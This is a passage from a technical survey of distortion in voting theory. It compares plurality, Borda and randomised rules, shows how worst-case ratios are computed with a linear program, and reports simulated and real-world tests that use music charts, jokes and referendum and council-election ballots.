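Suppose that in a large electorate, 90 per cent of the voters are scattered, all about one unit apart with small random differences, so their preferences share no pattern. The other 10 per cent form a tight cluster ten units away and all have the same favourite among any set of candidates from the cluster. If 100 candidates are drawn from this electorate, about 90 will be scattered and 10 will come from the cluster. Under plurality, each scattered candidate gets about 1 per cent of the votes, while the cluster's favourite gets 10 per cent and wins. The winner's average distance from the voters is about 9, compared with 1.9 for a scattered candidate, a ratio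 of 4.7. With 1,000 candidates, a cluster of 1 per cent that is a hundred units away wins in the same way, and the ratio is about 50.

A scattered voter ranks all 90 scattered candidates above the cluster's favourite, so under Borda that ballot gives the favourite 9 points and the scattered candidates an average of 54.5. Across all voters, the favourite averages 18 points and the scattered candidates 53.5, so Borda elects a scattered candidate.

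The general condition compares the same two groups. Let the points again run from 1 for first place to 0 for last. Suppose a share y of the voters is near the best location, and so is the same share of the candidates. Ignoring rounding, a rule has bounded expected distortion exactly when some fixed y below 1 satisfies the following for all large m:

y · (average of the top ym scores − the next score) > (1 − y) · (1 − average of the bottom ym scores).

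The left side of the inequality is the least that nearby voters add to an average nearby candidate's lead over a distant one. The right side is the most that distant voters can take away from it. If the inequality holds, an average nearby candidate beats every distant one, so no distant candidate can win. Here are the values of the two sides for 100 candidates and y = 0.9.

| Rule | Left side | Right side | Expected distortion as m grows |
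|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.41 | 0.06 | bounded |
| Approve the top half | 0.50 | 0.06 | bounded |
| Harmonic | 0.04 | 0.10 | unbounded |
| Plurality | 0.01 | 0.10 | unbounded |
| Veto | 0 | 0.001 | unbounded |

For plurality the condition reduces to 1/m > 1 − y, so the share of voters near the best location would have to approach 1 as the number of candidates grows. Veto fails because a nearby voter gives a distant candidate the same point as a nearby one, unless the voter ranks the distant candidate last. In most cases one can tell from the scores whether the distortion is bounded. With many candidates, it is bounded if the score drops noticeably somewhere between the two ends of the ballot, and unbounded if the score is almost constant there at a level below 1.

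In the proof, a candidate is "near" the best location if it is within 3r of it, where r is the radius of the smallest ball around that location that contains a share y of the voters. Voters in the ball are at most 2r from every candidate in it and more than 2r from any candidate over 3r from its centre, so they rank every candidate in the ball above these distant ones. The winner is therefore almost always within 3r of the best location. About 1 − y of the voters are at least r from that location, so the lowest average distance is at least (1 − y)r. The winner's average distance is thus at most about 1 + 3/(1 − y) times the lowest. For Borda, any y above 2/3 satisfies the condition when m is large, which gives the bound of 10 that Cheng and colleagues state.

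These results distinguish between the rules only when there are many candidates. With five candidates, every rule has an expected distortion of at most 6, even one that always elects the worst of the five, so Borda's bound of 16 adds no information. The general bound for m candidates is m + 1, which stays below 16 for up to 14 candidates.

### Whether real candidates are representative

These proofs use no data on actual candidates. People choose to stand, parties select them, and both may respond to who else is running, so drawing candidates independently from the electorate is a strong assumption. The assumption excludes Borda's bad election almost by definition, because a party that nominates four near-copies of one candidate isn't drawing at random.

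Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing the candidates at random, so that they do resemble the voters, as a partial step towards filling offices by lot. Voters would still choose among the people drawn, which may ease the worry that a lottery puts incompetent people in office. But in *Of the People* they call their model far too simple to give reliable insight into the merits of such systems.

A small departure from the assumption has a limited effect on the guarantee when there are two candidates. Suppose each candidate is drawn from the voters with probability 90 per cent and can otherwise come from anywhere. Both come from the voters 81 per cent of the time, and the expected ratio on a line is then at most 1.17. The ratio is at most 3 the rest of the time, so the overall expectation is at most 0.81 · 1.17 + 0.19 · 3, or about 1.52. The same argument gives no useful bound for Borda with 20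 candidates, because at least one candidate comes from outside the voters in 88 per cent of elections, and the worst-case ratio is then 39. Cheng and colleagues leave open how quickly the guarantees weaken as the candidate and voter populations grow apart. Answering this would first require a measure of the difference between them that doesn't change when all distances are doubled.

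## Distortion computed for single elections, simulated and real

The guarantees so far cover many elections and allow for the worst set of ballots. Anyone with the ballots of a single election can instead compute exactly how bad its winner could be.

### Two candidates

In a two-candidate election where a share α of the voters prefers the winner, the worst-case distortion is exactly 2/α − 1.

A lottery can do better than electing either candidate with certainty. Let α be the majority's share and p the probability that the lottery elects the majority's candidate. The expected ratio can be as high as 1 + 2p(1 − α)/α if the minority's candidate is better, and 1 + 2(1 − p)α/(1 − α) if the majority's candidate is better. The best lottery makes these two values equal, with p = α²/(α² + (1 − α)²).

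| Majority | Worst ratio if the majority's candidate wins | Worst ratio if the other wins | Worst ratio of the best lottery | Its probability for the majority's candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.92 | 3.08 | 2.00 | 52% |
| 60% | 2.33 | 4.00 | 1.92 | 69% |
| 75% | 1.67 | 7.00 | 1.60 | 90% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 19.00 | 1.22 | 99% |

A candidate who wins with 51 per cent of the vote could have a total distance anywhere from 1 to 2.92 times the optimum. With 90 per cent, the total distance is at most 1.22 times the optimum, and a lottery brings almost no improvement.

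### A linear program for larger elections

The election at the start of the report has 40 ballots ranked a, b, c; 35 ranked c, b, a; and 25 ranked b, c, a. The two-candidate inequality gives an upper bound of about 4.7 on the distortion of the instant-runoff winner, c. No metric consistent with the ballots reaches that bound, but a linear program finds the true maximum.

The direct way to compute an election's distortion is to treat every distance between two points as an unknown and write down the triangle inequalities for every three points. With 201 voters and 15 candidates, this takes nearly five million inequalities. Frank and Lederer need about 51,000, because the worst metric is always a biased one, in which the candidates' distances to the optimal candidate o determine all other distances.

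For a fixed lottery and an assumed best candidate o, the unknowns are the distance x(c) from each candidate c to o and the distance d(v,c) from each voter v to each candidate c. The program maximises the lottery's expected social cost under five conditions.

1. x(o) = 0, and no x(c) is negative.
2. d(v,o) ≥ (x(c) − x(c′))/2 whenever v ranks c above c′.
3. d(v,c) ≤ d(v,o) + x(c′) whenever c′ is c itself or v ranks c above c′.
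4. d(v,c) + d(v,o) ≥ x(c).
5. All voters' distances to o add up to 1.

The fifth condition only fixes the scale, so that the maximum equals the ratio. The distortion on the profile is the largest answer found by solving the program once with each candidate as o. For 201 voters and 15 candidates, this takes about 20 seconds on one core of a desktop chip.

Every biased metric meets the five conditions after rescaling, so the answer cannot be too low. It might seem that it could be too high, because the program ignores the distances between voters, and a solution need not be a metric. Frank and Lederer show that any solution can be repaired. If a voter is nearer to some candidate than to o, or nearer to a lower-ranked candidate than to a higher-ranked one, raise the smaller distance until the two are equal. This breaks none of the conditions and cannot reduce the lottery's cost. For any voters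 v and w and any candidates c and c′, the repaired distances then satisfy

d(v,c) ≤ d(v,o) + x(c) ≤ d(v,o) + d(w,o) + d(w,c) ≤ d(v,c′) + d(w,c′) + d(w,c).

The first step follows from condition 3, the second from condition 4 for voter w, and the third holds because no voter is now farther from o than from c′. A table of costs comes from a metric exactly when it satisfies this four-distance inequality, so a metric with these distances exists.

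For the 100 ballots, the calculation is small enough to do by hand.

| Who wins | Worst ratio | Best candidate in that case |
|---|---|---|
| a (plurality) | 4.00 | b or c |
| c (instant runoff) | 2.73 | b |
| b (Copeland's rule, Borda) | 2.33 | a |
| Random dictatorship: a 40%, b 25%, c 35% | 2.25 | b |
| Best lottery: a 28%, b 42%, c 30% | 1.96 | any of the three |

The worst metric for c puts the 25 voters who rank b first at b, two units from a and c. Every other voter is one unit from b, one unit from their first choice and three units from their last. The social cost is 75 for b and 205 for c. So c, the instant-runoff winner, is a much safer choice than the two-candidate inequality implied, though still not as safe as b.

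### Letting the computation choose the winner

Anagnostides and colleagues credit Goel and colleagues with the rule that elects the candidate with the lowest worst-case ratio on the given ballots. They also show that this rule can do much better than Plurality Matching, which has the best possible guarantee. On some profiles, Plurality Matching elects a candidate whose worst-case ratio is almost 3, although another candidate's is close to 1.

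One such profile is the election with 100 different favourites in which everybody ranks o second. Each favourite can have a ratio of 2.98. But 99 of the 100 voters prefer o to any given rival, so o's ratio is at most 2/0.99 − 1, or about 1.02. Both rules have the same guarantee of 3, and the difference between them shows up only when the ratios are calculated from the ballots.

Researchers have done the same for utilities that sum to 1 for each voter. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2024) motivate *Computational Aspects of Distortion* by noting that ballots in practice often have some structure, which may rule out the examples behind the worst-case bounds. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* has the same motivation and calls the cases behind many lower bounds "pathological".

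Ebadian and colleagues prove that in the worst utilities for any given ballots, each voter spreads the whole point evenly over their top r candidates and gives the rest nothing. The adversary can choose r separately for each voter, which keeps the program small. In the metric version, the voters are not independent, because the numbers x(c) are the same for everyone.

They also compute the exact worst-case distortion of randomised scoring rules, which elect each candidate with probability proportional to their points. With up to five candidates, the exact values are much lower than the known growth rates suggest, and the rules with the lowest values are not the ones with the best growth rates.

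### Simulated elections

Frank and Lederer applied their program to 840,000 simulated elections. They generated rankings in 14 ways, which belong to four families. They combined each way with 5, 10 or 15 candidates and with 20 electorate sizes from 11 to 201 voters, and drew 1,000 profiles for each combination.

- Under *impartial culture*, each voter draws a ranking uniformly at random.
- In seven spatial models, voters and candidates are random points in a cube with 1, 3, 5 or 15 dimensions or in a ball with 3, 5 or 15, and voters rank by distance.
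- In three versions of the Mallows model, ballots are noisy copies of one central ranking. An average ballot reverses 25, 35 or 45 per cent of its pairs.
- In three urn models, each voter draws a ranking and returns it with many copies, so that later voters often draw the same one. In the strongest version, only one draw in seven still comes from the urn's original contents by the 21st voter.

The comparison covered random dictatorship, the ordinary maximal lottery, a version of it that uses only majority results, the rule with the distortion bound of 2.753, and a randomised Plurality Veto, which draws uniformly from all candidates who can win Plurality Veto under some order of the voters.

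The averages mostly lie between 2 and 2.5, and the variance is typically between 0.01 and 0.05 (a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2). The rule with the bound of 2.753 was the steadiest. Its average was between 2 and 2.15 in almost every setting, and in the spatial models its highest value in each batch of 1,000 profiles was only 2.2 to 2.4.

Random dictatorship did well when rankings were uniformly random but clearly worse than the other rules when rankings had more structure, because it often misses a strong compromise candidate. Its lowest distortion in a batch was usually at least 2, even where other rules chose winners with much lower distortion. The two-candidate formula has the same minimum, since 1 + 2s is at least 2 whenever s is a majority.

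The two maximal lotteries had almost identical averages and were weakest on a line with five candidates. A Condorcet winner always exists on a line, and both lotteries elect this candidate with certainty, even when the candidate beats a neighbour very narrowly and the ratio can be close to 3. The randomised Plurality Veto did best on the line, because it spreads its probability over candidates near the Condorcet winner. In the three-dimensional cube, its average was below 2 with five candidates but above 2.2 with fifteen. Frank and Lederer suspect that it spreads its probability too widely when there are many candidates.

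Most simulated elections were far from the worst case, but under the urn models every rule came close to its worst-case bound on some profile. When large blocs submit identical rankings, the blocs can easily have different first choices and the same second choice, which is the bad election for random dictatorship. Party supporters who copy a recommended ranking would form such blocs.

Frank and Lederer concluded that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic by comparing these averages with bounds of 2.753 to 4. The newer lottery by Cai and colleagues has a ratio of at most 2.1248 on every profile, which is within the range of 2 to 2.15 that the best rule in the experiments reached on average. For randomised rules, the ratio on the worst profile is therefore now close to the ratio on a typical one. The experiments tested only randomised rules, so no such comparison exists for plurality, Borda,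 Copeland's rule or instant runoff.

### Uniformly random rankings

Frank and Lederer also prove that under impartial culture, if a rule's distortion with m candidates is finite, its expected distortion on the profile ends up between 2 and 2 + 1/(m − 1) as the number of voters grows.

Large random profiles come close to the perfectly balanced one, in which every ranking is equally common and the ratio is easy to calculate. Frank and Lederer prove that the worst metric for this profile puts all the other candidates two units from o. Voters who rank o first are at o, and everyone else is one unit from it. With five candidates, 20 per cent of voters rank o first, so the average distance to o is 0.8.

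- Half of the voters rank c above o and are at distance 1 from c.
- The 20 per cent at o are at distance 2.
- The other 30 per cent rank c below o and are at distance 3.

The average distance to c is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the ratio is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, which is 2 + 1/(m − 1) for m = 5. A lottery that elects o with probability p(o) has a ratio of 2.25 − 1.25 · p(o). The adversary assigns the role of o to the candidate with the lowest probability, so the ratio is 2 for a uniform lottery and 2.25 for any deterministic rule.

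The distortion of random dictatorship tends to 2, because first choices are spread almost evenly in a large random electorate. The distortion of randomised Plurality Veto tends to 2 + 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of candidates, because the rule almost always leaves out at least one candidate. With 15 candidates, the two limits differ by only 0.07.

The theorem covers even perverse rules, such as electing the candidate with the *fewest* first places among those with at least half the average share. At least 1/(2m) of the voters prefer the winner to any rival, so the rule's distortion is at most 4m − 1 and the theorem applies. With many voters and five candidates, its distortion under impartial culture is 2.25, the same as for Plurality Veto with a fixed order of voters. No candidate stands out when rankings are uniformly random, so all sensible rules and some silly ones have similar distortion.

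### Music charts and motor racing

For real data, Frank and Lederer used Spotify's daily charts from 2017, which list the 200 most-played songs in each of 53 countries. The countries are the voters, the songs are the candidates, and each day is an election. Countries chart different songs, so they used the largest groups of countries and songs in which every country ranks every song. These groups typically have 40 to 50 countries and about 20 songs.

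The results resemble those for the spatial and Mallows models. The randomised Plurality Veto and the rule with the bound of 2.753 were typically only slightly better than the maximal lotteries, and random dictatorship was often much worse. From January to March one song often dominated the charts, and every rule except random dictatorship then had a very low ratio. Such profiles rarely occur in the simulated data, so Frank and Lederer suggest that their simulations may still be too pessimistic.

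Plurality Veto did surprisingly well for elections with so many candidates, possibly because it can only elect a song that tops at least one country's chart, and few songs do.

Anagnostides and colleagues computed which candidate had the lowest distortion in Eurovision song contests and Formula One seasons. It was usually the actual winner, so in these cases the official scoring systems chose first place about as well as direct optimisation did.

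None of these are elections in which voters state their own preferences about an outcome that affects them. A country's chart adds up millions of listeners, and it is hard to see what cost a country bears when another song tops the list. The experiments are better evidence about patterns in rankings than about the harm a bad winner does.

### Drawing the distances as well

All of these computations use typical ballots but still assume the worst-case distances consistent with those ballots. In the spatial models, Frank and Lederer know the positions but use them only to produce the rankings.

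The distortion computed from ballots can be much higher than the true ratio. For example, if voters are spread evenly between −1 and 1 on a line, with candidate a at −0.1 and b at 0.3, everyone to the left of 0.1 prefers a, and a wins with 55 per cent. The average distance is 0.505 to a and 0.545 to b, so the better candidate has won and the true ratio is 1. Even electing b would have raised the average distance by only 8 per cent. Yet the distortion of a on these ballots is 2/0.55 − 1, or 2.64, because the same ballots could come from 55 per cent of the voters halfway between the candidates and 45 per cent exactly at b.

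In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024) draw positions or utilities, let a rule choose between two candidates at a time, and use the drawn values to compare the choice with the better of the two. With majority rule and only two candidates, the highest average ratio they found was 5/2 − ln 4, or about 1.11. It occurs with two voters who each have a random utility u for one candidate and 1 − u for the other. The voters disagree half of the time, and the tie-break picks the worse candidate in half of those cases. When it does, the average ratio is about 1.45. With more voters, the overall average approaches 1.

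An average this close to 1 is weaker evidence for majority rule than it seems, because choosing the winner by coin toss would also average close to 1. With 1,000 voters whose utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, each candidate's total is about 500, and the two totals differ by about 10 on average. The average ratio is then about 1.01 for a coin toss and 1.002 for majority rule.

An older measure, social utility efficiency, avoids this problem by scoring a randomly chosen winner at 0 per cent and the best candidate at 100. Robert Weber introduced it in 1977 under the name "effectiveness", and he calculated that majority rule reaches 81.6 per cent with two candidates and a very large random electorate. In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit used a variant of this measure to compare 36 voting methods in simulations with a spatial model. Borda and the methods that always elect a Condorcet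 winner did best, and instant runoff and plurality did much worse.

Delemazure and colleagues find a similar order among the rules with 30 voters and up to 15 candidates, using random utilities, random points in a plane, and real ratings of 16 bars by 95 people. In all three datasets, the average ratio for Borda and Copeland is lower than for majority rule and falls as candidates are added, while the ratio for plurality is higher than for majority rule and rises. On a line, however, Borda does worse than majority rule. The order in the three datasets is closer to what people usually expect of these rules than the worst-case order, in which Borda ties with plurality.

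Borda does well here because where voters rank the other candidates indicates how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. Delemazure and colleagues give an example with 102 candidates. Suppose 51 per cent of voters rank x first, y second and the other hundred candidates below them, while 49 per cent rank y first, then the hundred, and x last. Intuitively y is the better choice, since the first group barely distinguishes between x and y and the second puts a hundred candidates between them. If utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected total for 100 voters is 51 for x and 98.5 for y.

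The adversary can put y and the hundred other candidates at a single point, so their positions on the ballots carry no information. The worst-case ratio on this profile is then 2.92 for x and 3.08 for y, as in a two-candidate election split 51 to 49 per cent. A rule that minimises distortion on each profile would therefore elect x. This is a serious objection to using the linear program to choose winners, even on ordinary ballots.

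The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about lotteries. If 51 per cent of voters prefer one candidate and the rest prefer another, the lottery with the best worst-case guarantee elects the minority's candidate almost half of the time. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that randomising brings no gain when the ballots are fixed and the score is averaged over utilities. Given the ballots, each candidate has a fixed expected score. A lottery's expected score is an average of these, so it can't exceed the highest one.

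Some studies use ratings that people actually gave. *The distortion of distributed voting* (2019) draws groups of 100 users who had rated the same eight jokes, rescales each user's ratings to sum to 1, and divides each group into districts that vote separately. The average loss grows with the number of districts, and plurality, Borda and the harmonic rule behave very similarly. This average is partly a worst-case measure, because for each group the study keeps only the worst of 100 random divisions into districts.

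### When averaging does not help

Random utilities can still produce large ratios. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) divide the best candidate's expected total utility by the winner's. They prove that for every voting rule, randomised or not, this ratio can be of order m.

Caragiannis and Fehrs give an example with many more voters than candidates. Each voter has utility 1 for each candidate with probability 1/(nm) and utility 0 otherwise, so on average only one voter-candidate pair has utility 1. With probability at least 63 per cent, at least one such pair exists. That voter ranks the candidate first, but one vote is hard to detect among the roughly n/m first places that every candidate receives by chance. They show that no rule's winner has an expected total utility above 4/m, so the ratio of the best candidate's expected total to the winner's is at least about 0.16m.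 Picking a candidate at random, without looking at the ballots, never gives a ratio worse than m.

The result depends on strong preferences being rare. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, even a random winner has a ratio of at most 2. It also depends on the voting rule using only rankings. When all utilities are 0 or 1, asking each voter for their utility for one candidate is enough to make the ratio constant. The result concerns utilities without a metric, so it doesn't conflict with the constant bounds for metric costs.

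### Political ballots

Nobody appears to have published distortion values computed from the ballots of a political election with several candidates. For a referendum, the two-candidate formula can be used. In 2016, 51.9 per cent of British voters chose to leave the European Union, so the worst ratio is 2/0.519 − 1 = 2.85 for leaving and 2/0.481 − 1 = 3.16 for remaining, assuming that the voters' costs fit some metric.

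Scottish council elections are well suited to computing distortion with more candidates. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) uses 1,070 of them, held between 2007 and 2022, with about 5.5 million ballots. The median ward has 4,863 voters, while the simulations have at most 201.

The program can handle many voters because it needs only one set of unknowns for each different ballot. Voters with identical ballots can share the same distances, since averaging their distances breaks none of the program's conditions and leaves every candidate's total unchanged. With seven candidates, there are at most 5,040 complete rankings.

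One difficulty is that these wards elect several councillors, while the program evaluates a single winner. The other is that most voters rank only some of the candidates. According to *Proportionality in Practice* (2025), 13 per cent of the Scottish ballots are complete and about 14 per cent name just one candidate. The Spotify experiment avoided this problem by keeping only complete rankings, but doing the same here would discard most of the ballots.

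The linear program can handle incomplete ballots by omitting the condition for each missing comparison, but the result then depends heavily on how one interprets the missing comparisons. Suppose 45 per cent of voters rank a above b, 35 per cent rank b above a, and 20 per cent rank neither. If the adversary may place the last group anywhere, a's ratio against b can reach 2/0.45 − 1 = 3.44. If the calculation assumes that these voters would have split evenly, a has 55 per cent support and the ratio is at most 2.64. If it leaves them out, a has 56.25 per cent of the remaining voters and the ratio is at most 2.56.
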